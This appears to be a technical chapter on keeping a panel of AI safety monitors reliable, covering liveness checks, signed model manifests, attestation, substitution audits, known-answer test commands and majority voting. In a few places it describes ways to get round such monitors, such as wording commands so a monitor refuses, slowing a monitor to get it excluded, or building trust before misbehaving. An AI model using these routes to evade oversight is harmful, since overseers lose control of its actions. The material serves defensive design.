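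Rook waits much longer. By default it checks each Ceph monitor every 45 seconds and replaces one only after it has been down for ten minutes, long enough for the panel in the example to judge 10,000 commands. Ceph can tolerate the wait because the storage system can't do anything unless a majority of its monitors are running, and a dead monitor can't count toward that majority. Until the monitor is replaced, though, the system has less spare capacity. According to Rook's documentation, short intervals cause too many replacements, and long ones risk a second failure before the first replacement is ready. A safety system can also separate excluding a component from replacing it, so that it stops counting C within seconds but waits several minutes before replacing it.

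### Proof of liveness with each verdict

No heartbeat setting removes the delay completely, because a heartbeat shows that C was running a moment ago and the system needs to know about the command in front of it. The remedy is to require proof of liveness with every verdict. The simplest proof is a deadline. The system sends the command to C, and if no verdict comes back within, say, two seconds, it records that C gave no valid verdict on this command. When C crashes, the very next command shows it. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) proposes a hardware version, in which one unit sends a request to a processor and a watchdog raises an interrupt if the answer doesn't arrive in time. (A watchdog is a timer or small circuit that reacts when the device it monitors fails to respond correctly.)

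A deadline is still a timeout, so it also produces errors. If 0.5% of a working monitor's replies take longer than two seconds, the system loses five verdicts a minute from that monitor alone. But each error affects only one command, and the monitor's next verdict counts as usual. How to handle a command whose deadline has passed is a separate policy decision. Heartbeats are still useful because they can reveal a dead monitor while no commands are coming in.

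A prompt reply may still belong to a different command, as happened when C restarted and worked through its backlog. To prevent this, the system attaches a new sequence number to each request, and the collecting software discards any reply that doesn't carry the number of the command now waiting. *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* (2015) analyses a control circuit in which two sensors protect their messages in a similar way. A checksum detects damage in transmission, and an "alive counter", which advances with each message, detects a link that keeps repeating the same message.

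The program that calls the model should attach the number, since a model asked to copy it may copy it wrongly. That program must not fail open by replacing an error with "clear", because the false verdict would carry the correct number and pass the check.

### Prompt verdicts on old data

A live monitor can return a prompt, correctly numbered verdict based on outdated information. The problem is familiar in robotics. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, notes that a robot and its surroundings keep changing while the robot senses and computes, so a target can be out of date before the robot reaches for it. In one example, a gripper closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable or the movement late, and the failure alone isn't enough to tell which.

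Monitors of software agents can also rely on outdated data. Suppose monitor A judges a command to empty a temporary folder, using a list of files that the system refreshes every 30 seconds. Since the last refresh, another program has moved the customer database into that folder. The database isn't on A's list, so A clears a command that would delete it. The data also keeps aging after the verdict. If the list is 30 seconds old when A starts, A takes two seconds to judge the command, and a person takes another minute to approve it, the command runs based on information that is 92 seconds old.

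Each verdict should therefore carry the time of the oldest input used to produce it. Just before the command runs, the system should compare that time, rather than the time of the reply, with the clock. If the data are too old for that kind of command, the verdict is no longer valid and the system has to request another.

### Watchdogs that pose questions

According to In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, early watchdogs were separate chips beside the processor, usually connected to it by a single pin. The processor had to send a signal regularly. A program stuck in the wrong loop can sometimes keep sending that signal, so stricter watchdogs require the processor to calculate an answer.

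Car engine controllers use this method as part of EGAS, a scheme named after the electronic accelerator pedal. A working group of German car manufacturers created it to standardize how these controllers are monitored. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's blog post, describes its three levels. Level 1 controls the engine. Level 2 is software that monitors level 1's inputs, outputs and operation and reacts to faults. Level 3 checks the hardware that runs the first two levels, as dSPACE, a supplier of automotive test equipment, also explains. Level 3 therefore needs an independent module, which tests the controller with questions and can trigger a reaction without the controller's help.

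Texas Instruments describes a chip that checks a controller by giving it a number called a token. The controller performs a fixed series of arithmetic operations on the token and sends back the results. The chip records a bad event if any result is wrong, out of order, or outside the permitted time window, whether too early or too late. Texas Instruments' *Watchdog Sequence Events and Status Updates* explains that, in a related design, the chip lowers its failure counter by one after a good round and generates a new question. Because the question changes, a controller stuck on one answer will soon fail the check.

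*Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis without Modularization* analyses a circuit in which the watchdog responds to an early, late or wrong answer by opening an emergency switch that cuts off the output. The switch is separate from the controller, which matters because a broken controller may be unable to turn itself off. The EGAS guidelines also require a test of the shutoff paths in every driving cycle, the period between starting the engine and stopping it. They call for a separate, defined reaction to "assumed" and "confirmed" defects, so the controller can respond cautiously to the first sign of a defect without treating it as proof.

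The watchdog needs to be independent enough of the component it monitors to keep working when that component fails. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* gives a separate clock and a separate power supply as examples. For monitor C, this means running the watchdog on another server.

A correct answer shows that the processor can calculate and that its program is following the expected steps, but the engine calculations could still be wrong, which is why EGAS has a level 2. Solving a sum likewise shows that a language-model monitor is running, but not that it can recognise a dangerous command. The system needs test commands with known verdicts to check that, and these test integrity as well as liveness.

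### Replies that contain no verdict

Language-model monitors can also respond on time without giving a verdict on the current case. The server may return an error, the text may be impossible to parse, or the model may refuse to discuss the command. All three should count as liveness failures.

*The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, by Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, describes a detector that marks a computer as "suspected" when there is evidence that it is ignoring requests, and as "exposed" only when there is proof that it has departed from its specification. A suspected computer can return to good standing, since a long message delay may have caused the suspicion. Likewise, one refusal from monitor C means that C gave no valid verdict on that command, but it doesn't prove that C is broken, so C's next verdict can still count. A long run of refusals or errors, however, justifies excluding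 C until someone has looked at it.

The log should record the three kinds of failure separately because they need different responses. A retry may succeed after a server error, if it fits within the original deadline, but it often won't after a refusal, since the same command may trigger another one.

Refusals also differ from crashes because they may depend on whether the command is dangerous. If a monitor refused on 5% of dangerous commands and 0.1% of harmless ones, a refusal would multiply the odds of danger by 50, slightly more than the 45 for an alarm from the healthy monitor in the earlier example. A designer who has measured such rates could reasonably treat a refusal as an alarm. Treating it as "clear" would be the worst choice, because an attacker could then get a command approved by wording it so that the monitor refuses to read it.

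### Re-examining what a dead component missed

A system that relies on heartbeats can make up for the detection delay by re-examining the commands that ran in the meantime. It has to start from the last heartbeat it received, because it can't tell when after that C failed. In the example, 180 seconds pass between that heartbeat and the third missed one, so the system has 3,000 commands to re-examine. C probably judged about 500 of them while it was still working. If the replacement monitor can handle 1,500 commands a minute and 1,000 new ones arrive each minute, it clears the backlog in six minutes.

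The system must keep a record of each command, the data the monitors used to judge it and the time of every passed check. Haeberlen and colleagues sketch a detection system, PeerReview, that relies on such records. Each computer logs its inputs and outputs. An auditor periodically requests the log entries since the last audit, replays the inputs on a reference copy and compares the outputs. PeerReview assumes that the program always gives the same output for the same input, so any difference proves a fault. Language models often give different outputs for the same input. If a monitor that uses one returned "clear" and a second run returns "alarm", that is a reason to look at the command, but it doesn't prove that the monitor had failed.

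Haeberlen and colleagues say an advantage of checking later is that one computer can answer immediately while others check its work when they are less busy. But they add that detection after the fact doesn't help when the damage is serious and irreversible, such as the deletion of every copy of an important document. In the running example, re-examination would find the database deletion within minutes, but if no backup existed, the data would be gone. Commands that could do such damage need current, valid verdicts before they run, while later re-examination can be enough for commands the system can undo.

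## Checking that a model is the approved one and works correctly

A monitor can answer every command on time and still be the wrong model or a damaged copy of the right one. Operators therefore also need to check that the stored files are the ones they approved, that the server is running those files, and that the monitor still gives correct verdicts. Each of these needs a separate check, because a server may not have loaded the approved files, and a correctly loaded model can still calculate wrongly.

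### Hashes and signed manifests

The approved version of monitor C consists of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its prompt, its alarm threshold and the code that runs it. A cryptographic hash, a short number of fixed length calculated from a whole file, shows whether any of these files has changed. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits whether the file holds one line of text or 60 gigabytes of weights. Changing one bit of the file gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

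Someone who can replace a model file may also be able to replace the hash stored beside it, so publishers sign their hashes. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation. It works as follows:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model's folder and writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
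2. It signs the whole manifest with a private key, which only the publisher holds, and saves the signature in a separate file.
3. The user's software verifies the signature with the matching public key. This shows that the manifest came from the holder of the private key and has not changed since.
4. The user's software hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The single signature also protects the combination of files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that with a separate signature for each file, users could mix validly signed files that don't belong together. In its demonstration, deleting one configuration file from a signed model makes verification fail. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has used this signing format for every model it publishes in its NGC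 catalog.

The supplier's signature shows where monitor C's weights came from, but an outdated version that the operators never tested would also have a valid signature. The signature also doesn't cover the operators' own prompt and threshold. The operators therefore need to sign a manifest of everything they approved and let C start only if its files match the manifest.

Settings and prompts can change a model's behavior as much as new weights can. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its programming agent to three changes in the software around the model. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, another had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and the third added a system prompt line limiting the length of replies. The changes did not affect the service that runs the model, so hashing the weights would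 not have detected them.

The prompt change also shows that a signed manifest can't correct a mistaken approval. Anthropic had tested the new line for several weeks without finding a problem, and only a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance. A signed manifest also doesn't show that the files ever worked. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines non-functional model files in public registries, all of them quantized (stored at lower numerical precision to save memory). A publisher can sign such a file, and every later signature check will confirm that it is the original.

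Signing is most valuable against deliberate tampering. *Position* (Meiklejohn et al., 2025) warns that an attacker could replace an open model with a malicious one, and reports that attackers have already exploited some of these models' supply-chain risks. A model altered to misbehave only on rare inputs will probably pass any test that doesn't contain those inputs, but its hash will differ from the approved model's.

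### Remote attestation and the state of memory

A hash check shows what is on the disk, but the server may still be running a model that it loaded last week. Remote attestation is a way for a server to prove to another computer which software it loaded. (The word also appears in descriptions of model signing, where it means a signed statement about files.)

When the server starts, each program hashes the next one before launching it and passes the hash to a security chip or a protected part of the processor. The chip combines each new hash with those it already holds, and software can't undo this without restarting the machine. To check the server, the operators' computer sends it a random number. The chip signs that number together with its record of hashes, using a key that never leaves the chip. The operators' computer verifies the signature and compares the record with the expected one.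 For monitor C, the program that loads the model must also hash the weights, prompt and threshold, because otherwise the signed record covers only the software around them.

The random number shows that the report isn't an old one sent again, but the hashes in it date from when the software loaded, which may be weeks ago. Since then, an intruder, a bug or a memory fault may have changed the copy of the weights in memory, or an administrator may have sent a new threshold to the running program. Operators can catch more of these changes by recording every change of settings in the same chip and regularly hashing the weights in memory. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing 60 gigabytes takes 30 seconds, so an hourly check would be practical. The check covers only the stored weights, so it won't detect a faulty processor's errors in calculating with them.

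### Testing a remote service from its replies

If a supplier hosts monitor C's model and offers no attestation, the operators can check the model only through its replies. The supplier might save money by answering some or all requests with a cheaper model. Replacing the model completely is fairly easy to detect. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a method that distinguishes 42 versions of language models with over 95% accuracy using eight specially written queries. Replacing it for only some requests is harder to detect, because most replies still come from the right model.

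*API-TAIL* (2026), a test by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual replies that the claimed model would have been unlikely to write. The auditor needs a copy of that model's weights. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a reply, the model calculates the surprisal s, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to that token. It also calculates the surprisal H that it would expect on average at that point, and the variance σ². The reply's score is

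z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

where the sums run over all tokens in the reply. A score near zero is typical of the claimed model, and a large positive score means that the text is surprising.

Honest providers also serve the same model with different temperatures (a setting for how random the output is), repetition penalties and default prompts. These choices tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first finds the single temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. The test flags the service if this count is higher than almost any honest configuration would produce in the auditor's simulations.

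On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute wrote 10% of the replies, an audit of 200 requests detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request settings. But under ordinary user settings, the audit never detected one substitute, the claimed model's previous release served from its developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. Two earlier tests detected nothing in the main comparison. One of them, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), ranks each reply among replies generated locally for the same prompt. TokenRhythm adapted both tests itself, though, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

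Monitors' short replies make them harder to audit this way. In TokenRhythm's tests, the main substitute for one model was detectable 69% of the time from replies of up to 400 tokens but only 33% from replies of at most 30, though the two tests also differed in other settings. A monitor that answers only "alarm" or "clear" gives the auditor far less text, so the operators would have to send the same service separate requests that call for longer replies.

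Partial substitution does limited damage to a panel. Suppose 10% of C's requests go to a substitute that catches only half of all dangerous commands. C's miss rate rises from 10% to 14%, and the 2-of-3 vote's miss rate rises from 2.8% to 3.5%. If the substitute answered all of C's requests, the vote would miss 10% of dangerous commands.

A test for substitution can also miss changes that matter for a safety system. *API-TAIL* is designed to tolerate a new default prompt or repetition penalty, since an honest provider might add one. But the operators approved C after testing one configuration, and either change could alter its verdicts. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* addresses this kind of drift, in which a service keeps its model name but its configuration no longer matches the one that somebody evaluated.

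Tests for change compare a service's current behavior with its past behavior. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) sends the same set of prompts repeatedly and measures how much the replies differ from earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) searches for prompts on which the model is almost undecided between two next tokens. Even a small change to the model can change which token it picks, so the method needs few requests. Its reported cost is one thirtieth that of the next best method that uses only replies. Neither test needs the model's weights. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also works without the weights, but it tests relays, which are intermediaries that pass requests on to a model's official provider. It compares the relay's replies with those of the official service.

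A detected difference doesn't prove fraud. *KBF* (2026), which proposes another test, reports a study in which ten of 34 pairs of providers serving the same model looked further apart than different models did. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also warns that a dishonest supplier might avoid detection by recognising test queries and answering those with the right model. The cause of a change matters less for monitor C than for a customer who suspects overcharging, because any confirmed change means that the operators' earlier tests may no longer apply. That is reason enough to exclude C until they have repeated those tests.

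### Approved weights that compute wrongly

Processors sometimes return a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) reports about one fault per thousand devices and attributes many of the faults to silicon defects. If faults strike devices independently, a monitor that runs on eight graphics processors has about a 0.8% chance of using at least one faulty device. Whether a fault appears can depend on the data, the temperature, the voltage and the chip's age, so a device may pass its tests for months before it starts to fail. Meta also warns that corrupted results can bypass privacy or integrity policies, a kind of failure that a safety monitor should prevent.

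It is much less certain how often such a fault would change a monitor's verdict. Many published counts come from training, including the real faults studied in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025). *Silent data corruption*, a page of technical notes, cites six cases that Meta found while training a model on 16,000 graphics processors for 54 days, or about one detected case per 400 years of processor time. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in a data-center graphics processor, still describes the error patterns in such chips as underexplored. The average may also mislead, since a single defective chip can make the same mistake repeatedly.

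Faults in the software that runs a model can affect far more replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. None involved the models' weights.

The first bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of the model's requests until a routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. In a panel, one monitor could therefore receive a long run of degraded replies while another on the same service is unaffected.

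Another bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question. The third bug came from a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable next tokens, and the fault sometimes made that method drop the most probable one. Whether this happened depended on unrelated conditions, including which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround for a different problem had hidden the fault from December 2024 until Anthropic removed the workaround in August.

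Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A monitor that returns a single word has little chance to recover, since one wrong token can turn an alarm into a "clear". Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations, which it planned to run continuously on the systems that serve its users.

### Test commands with known answers

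Operators can check a monitor's verdicts most directly by giving it test commands whose correct verdicts they already know. They hide these among real commands, and both kinds pass through the same servers, settings and software. The system records which commands are tests, never executes them and leaves their verdicts out of its real decisions. The monitor should receive nothing that distinguishes a test from a real command.

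Meta (2022) found a similar advantage for tests run beside live work when it looked for silent errors in its processors. It compared long tests run during maintenance with tests lasting a fraction of a second on machines in use. Both kinds of test found the same 70% of the faults, but the short tests took about 15 days and the maintenance tests took about six months. Only the maintenance tests found another 23%, and only the short tests found the remaining 7%, so Meta recommends using both.

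Suppose the operators send monitor C ten commands known to be dangerous, and C passes if it returns "alarm" on at least seven. A healthy C catches each one with probability 0.9. The number it catches follows the same formula as the number of alarms in a vote, which gives a 1.3% chance that a healthy C catches six or fewer and wrongly fails the test. If C has deteriorated and now catches only half of all dangerous commands, it still passes with probability 176/1,024, or about 17%.

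A monitor stuck on "alarm" would score ten out of ten. To catch this, the operators can add ten commands known to be harmless and allow at most two false alarms. The table shows the chance of passing these tests and a longer one, which uses 40 commands of each kind, requires at least 30 correct alarms and allows at most four false ones.

| State of monitor C | 10 dangerous | 10 dangerous, 10 harmless | 40 dangerous, 40 harmless |
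|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (catches 90%, false alarms on 2%) | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| Catches 80%, false alarms on 2% | 88% | 88% | 84% |
| Catches 50%, false alarms on 2% | 17% | 17% | 0.1% |
| Random, each verdict equally likely | 17% | 0.9% | almost 0 |
| Stuck on "alarm" | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Stuck on "clear" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the longer test usually passes a monitor whose catch rate has fallen from 90% to 80%, although it now misses twice as many dangerous commands. The operators can detect smaller declines like this by adding up the results of many rounds. If C receives one dangerous test command a minute, it will judge 1,000 in about 17 hours. A healthy monitor will catch about 900 of these, rarely more than 20 above or below, while one whose catch rate has fallen to 80% will catch about 800.

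Frequent testing produces false failures. With one dangerous and one harmless test command a minute, a round of ten each takes ten minutes, and a healthy monitor would fail about two of the 144 rounds in a day. Requiring two failed rounds in a row before excluding the monitor reduces this to about one false exclusion in five weeks, but detection then takes at least 20 minutes if the fault begins at the start of a round. In that time, the panel in the running example judges 20,000 commands, 200 of them dangerous. With C down to 50%, the panel misses about 20 of the dangerous commands, compared with about six if C were healthy.

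Intermittent faults are especially hard to detect. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, a round of ten randomly timed test commands had about an 8% chance of including an affected one. When the bug peaked at 16% of requests, the chance was about 83%. A monitor might still have answered an affected command correctly, so passing a round would have been weak evidence that the bug was absent.

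The test commands also limit what the check can detect. Ten obvious deletions won't show that a monitor has stopped recognising data theft, so the set should cover each hazard that C is supposed to catch and include cases that a healthy C sometimes misses. Operators should also add new cases regularly, in case a supplier learns to recognise the old ones. To find out which faults the set misses, they can run it on a deliberately damaged copy of the monitor. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) simulates hardware faults by flipping single bits in the running totals of a model's calculations, and operators could damage the copy in the same way.

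### Comparison with peers

When known answers are scarce, the system can look for a monitor that disagrees with its peers unusually often. Many disagreements may reveal a pattern, though a single one shows very little. *Detecting Erroneous Classifiers in Batch Distributed Inference* (Shicht and Cassuto, 2025) studies this approach for classifiers that vote by simple majority, assuming that exactly one is faulty and randomly reverses some of its outputs.

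Shicht and Cassuto's simplest detector needs no prior information. It counts how often each classifier differs from the majority of the others over a batch of cases, and flags the one with the highest count. They tested it on four neural networks trained to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. When the faulty network reversed its outputs often enough, excluding the flagged network gave nearly the same accuracy as always excluding the faulty one. But the detector always flags a classifier, so it would exclude one of the four after every batch even if all were healthy.

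The simple detector would also flag the wrong monitor in the running example, which has 10,000 commands, 100 of them dangerous, and C stuck on "clear". Monitor A raises 288 alarms, 90 of them correct and 198 false. C never raises an alarm, so the majority of B and C is always "clear", and A differs from it 288 times. B likewise differs from the majority of A and C 288 times. C differs from the majority of A and B only when both raise an alarm, which happens about 85 times, so the dead monitor looks like the most reliable of the three. This problem doesn't arise in Shicht and Cassuto's analysis because it mostly assumes that both answers are equally common, whereas nearly all of the agent's commands are harmless.

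Another of their detectors avoids both problems if the operators have measured how the healthy monitors normally behave. It compares each monitor's share of alarms and its rate of agreement with each other monitor against the normal values. The detector flags a monitor as suspect if these figures would be very unlikely for a healthy one, and flags none if the evidence stays below a threshold. C's lack of alarms would stand out immediately, because it would normally raise about 288. Operators must keep the normal values up to date, however, because a change in the agent's work can alter them even when no monitor is faulty.

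Comparing monitors with each other can't establish which one is right. In *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) shows how many possibilities remain when nobody has the answer key. For one classifier that has labelled 1,000 items in two categories, there are about 168 million possible combinations of how many items belong to each category and how many of each it labelled correctly. Knowing how often the classifier used each label reduces these to about a quarter of a million, and comparing several classifiers can rule out more. But if two monitors agree and the third differs, the third may be faulty or the other two may share a fault. Aircraft have crashed after two faulty sensors outvoted a sound one. Sending all three monitors a few test commands with known answers can distinguish these cases.

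## Keep a fixed panel and outvote the failed component

Health checks take time, and some broken components pass them. In the running example, the system took 150 seconds on average to detect that monitor C had crashed. A monitor that had started missing half of all dangerous commands still passed a test of ten such commands 17% of the time. Masking avoids both problems because the system counts every output and relies on the working majority to override the bad ones.

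### The case for leaving the panel alone

A vote that can tolerate one bad output does so whether the monitor has crashed, its prompt has changed, or its processor is miscalculating. Nobody has to foresee the type of failure or write a test for it, and the vote protects against the first bad verdict as well as later ones. It also protects against intermittent faults, such as Anthropic's routing bug, which a short round of test commands could easily miss.

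A vote also has little logic that could go wrong. Three verdicts of "alarm" or "clear" have only eight possible combinations, or 27 if a verdict can also be missing, so engineers can test them all. Exclusion needs timers, failure records and rules for re-admission, and a mistake in any of these can remove a healthy component or bring back a broken one, as happened on a Boeing 777 whose software resumed using a failed sensor. Attackers can also exploit exclusion. If the system excludes a monitor for ten minutes after a few slow replies, an attacker who can briefly slow the strictest monitor can remove it for ten minutes. With a fixed panel, the attacker would have to slow it for every command.

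Schneider also argues, in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, that a designer who promises a system will work as long as no more than t components fail during a given period has stated exactly what the promise depends on. An average time between failures doesn't reveal those assumptions.

### From unreliable parts to triple modular redundancy

Von Neumann (1952) proposed majority voting as a way to build a reliable machine from parts that each misfire with a small probability ε, in lectures published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He calculated that without correction, errors build up in a simple memory circuit until its content is as likely to be wrong as right. His remedy was to feed the same information to several identical machines and accept the result that most of them produce.

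He also allowed for mistakes by the part that counts the votes. Suppose that each of three inputs is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voting part works, or if the majority is right and the voting part misfires. Together, these give a probability of

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

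Even with perfect inputs, the machine's error rate can't fall below ε, the error rate of its last voting part. If ε is 1/6 or more, repeated voting doesn't help, and the results drift towards being right only half the time. In the monitoring example, the last part is the software that collects the verdicts and blocks the command. If it misfires on 0.1% of commands, adding monitors can't bring the system's error rate below 0.1%.

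To get past this limit, von Neumann proposed carrying every signal on a bundle of lines and reading the bundle as a whole. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors, and judged this impractical with the technology of the time.

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed a much smaller scheme for computers that nobody could repair during use, such as those in spacecraft. In triple modular redundancy, designers build three copies of each module and pass their outputs through a majority vote. They also triple the voting circuit, so one failed voter doesn't have to bring down the computer. NASA later described the scheme as a popular form of static redundancy, in which the arrangement never changes. Other computers of the period kept unpowered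 spares and switched one in after discovering a permanent fault.

### The reliability of a 2-of-3 majority

Let R be the probability that a component works throughout a given period. If the components fail independently, all three work with probability R³. Exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R), because any one of the three may be the one that fails. The majority works in either case, so its reliability is

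R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

With R = 0.99, this gives 0.9997, so the chance of failure falls from 1% to 0.03%. With R = 0.9, it gives 0.972.

Voting lowers reliability if each component's reliability, R, is below 0.5, because most of the panel has then probably failed. The majority's reliability minus R is R(1 − R)(2R − 1), which is negative when R is below 0.5. With R = 0.4, the majority's reliability is only 0.352. Lyons and Vanderkulk conclude that redundancy can greatly improve a system that is already reliable but can't make an unreliable one reliable.

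The formula assumes that any two working components outvote the third, which requires the two to agree. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) notes that working computers agree as long as they all use the same input. Monitors that make their own mistakes don't always agree, even when they are working. When C is stuck on "clear", A and B outvote it only on the 81% of dangerous commands that both of them catch.

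A larger panel reduces this problem. The table assumes that each working monitor independently misses 10% of dangerous commands and that a simple majority decides.

| Panel | Dangerous commands missed, all working | One monitor stuck on "clear" | Two stuck on "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 monitors | 2.8% | 19% | 100% |
| 5 monitors | 0.9% | 5.2% | 27% |
| 7 monitors | 0.3% | 1.6% | 8.1% |

A five-monitor panel with one failed member still misses fewer dangerous commands than a single working monitor, and a seven-monitor panel with one failed member misses fewer than a panel of three working monitors. But the extra monitors help this much only if they err independently, and errors in real panels can be far from independent.

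### Middle-value selection

Two working thermometers rarely show the same number, so a vote on measurements can't require identical outputs. Middle-value selection uses the median reading. If two working thermometers read 300 and 302 degrees and a broken one reads 0, the system uses 300. If the broken one reads 950, the system uses 302.

Selecting the middle value works when at most f of 2f + 1 values are bad. At least f + 1 values, counting the middle one, are greater than or equal to it. At most f of these can be bad, so at least one good value is at least as high as the middle one. By the same reasoning, at least one good value is as low or lower. The middle value therefore always lies within the range of the good ones, however extreme the bad ones are, so engineers don't have to decide how far a sensor may deviate before they call it faulty.

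A failed component can still determine which end of the working components' range the system uses. This hardly matters for thermometers that agree to within two degrees, but matters much more for monitors that score the same command very differently. Middle-value selection is therefore better suited to combining measurements of one quantity than monitors' scores for one command.

### How many components a vote needs

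If f components may return anything, the working ones are guaranteed a majority only if there are at least f + 1 of them, which makes 2f + 1 in total. Schneider compares this with fail-stop components, which halt when they fail and let the others detect it. Then f + 1 are enough, because one still remains after f failures and its output is correct. Tolerating two failures takes five components in the first case and three in the second. With the extra two, the system doesn't have to find out which components have failed. The reduction is smaller for monitors, though, because a monitor that is still running can be wrong.

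The 2f + 1 figure also depends on everyone trusting a single program to count the votes. Suppose a designer doesn't want to rely on one program and runs two, X and Y, which have to reach the same decision. Monitor A sends "alarm" to both programs, and B sends "clear" to both. Monitor C has failed and sends "alarm" to X but "clear" to Y, so X blocks the command and Y allows it.

It might seem that X and Y could solve this by telling each other what C sent them. Lamport and colleagues show why they can't if any one of the three parties (C, X or Y) may be faulty:

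1. X has received "alarm" from C, and Y reports that it received "clear".
2. Either C sent different verdicts, or Y is misreporting what it received. X receives the same messages in both cases, so it can't tell them apart.
3. If Y is the faulty party, X has to use "alarm", because that is what a working C sent. X must therefore always use the verdict it received directly.
4. By the same reasoning, Y must use "clear" whenever C sends it "clear". If C is the faulty party, X and Y end up using different verdicts.

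A third counting program, Z, solves the problem. Each of the three sends the other two what it received from C, then takes the majority of the three reports. If Z is faulty and C works, X and Y each have two correct reports and at most one false one. If C is faulty, then X, Y and Z all work and have the same three reports, so they reach the same result.

Lamport and colleagues prove that agreement despite f faulty parties takes at least 3f + 1 parties, so tolerating one fault takes four. If a method worked with 3f parties, three computers could each simulate up to f of them and reach agreement even if one computer were faulty, which is impossible. Allowing the parties to differ by a small amount doesn't lower the minimum, so replacing verdicts with scores doesn't reduce the number of parties needed.

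Digital signatures let three parties cope with one fault. If C has to sign its verdicts, X and Y can forward the signed copies to each other. Nobody else can forge C's signature, so two contradictory verdicts with that signature prove that C is at fault. X and Y then hold the same evidence and can apply the same rule to it, for example by treating the contradiction as an alarm.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) restates both bounds for monitors that approve an AI agent's actions. More than 2f monitors are enough if the check has a factual answer and every monitor receives the same version of the action. The system needs more than 3f if several programs must agree on the outcome and either the agent may show different monitors different versions or working monitors may reasonably disagree. In Zanolini's design, one program receives a single copy of the action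 and forwards it to every monitor, so the agent can't show them different versions. The monitoring example also has one program that distributes the commands and counts the votes, so it needs 2f + 1 monitors, provided that program is reliable.

### Weighting components by their reliability

A simple majority gives every component the same influence, even if one is much more accurate than the others. Weighted voting also keeps every component on the panel, but weights each vote by the component's estimated reliability. Suppose there are two possible answers, each correct equally often, and a component errs with probability e whichever answer is correct. If the components err independently, the best weight for that component's vote is the logarithm of (1 − e)/e, a special case of the Chair–Varshney rule.

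If A is wrong 1% of the time, and B and C are each wrong 10% of the time, their weights are 4.6, 2.2 and 2.2. A outweighs the other two together, so the system always follows A and is wrong 1% of the time. A simple majority vote would be wrong 1.2% of the time.

A system can also weight components instead of excluding them. If a component's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, its weight drops from 2.2 to 1.4, and at 50% it reaches zero. The system never has to decide when to exclude a component, and a healthy component that makes several errors by chance loses only part of its influence.

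But the weights describe past performance. If A suddenly breaks, it still outweighs B and C together and controls every decision until the estimates reflect the failure. An attacker could exploit this by having an altered monitor behave well until it has a high weight. A designer can prevent such control by keeping each weight below half the total, but with three components, any two then outweigh the third, so the result is the same as a simple majority vote. Weighting is therefore more useful on larger panels, where it can change the outcome without giving any one component control.

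The estimates also need cases with known answers, because weights based on agreement with the other monitors could favour a monitor stuck on "clear". Zanolini notes that weighted voting is optimal when failures are independent, but that it is not optimal when monitors fail together, and that rules that count separate sources of evidence may then do better.

### Failures that accumulate

The main objection to masking is that failed components stay on the panel and may eventually form a majority. Von Neumann's model doesn't have this problem, because his parts misfire at random and may work correctly the next time. Lyons and Vanderkulk consider permanent failures. If components fail at a constant rate and last for an average time M, the chance that a majority still works after time t is

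3e^(−2t/M) − 2e^(−3t/M)

The table gives the results for components that last 1,000 hours on average and that nobody repairs.

| Hours since start | One component still works | At least two of three still work |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 97.5% |
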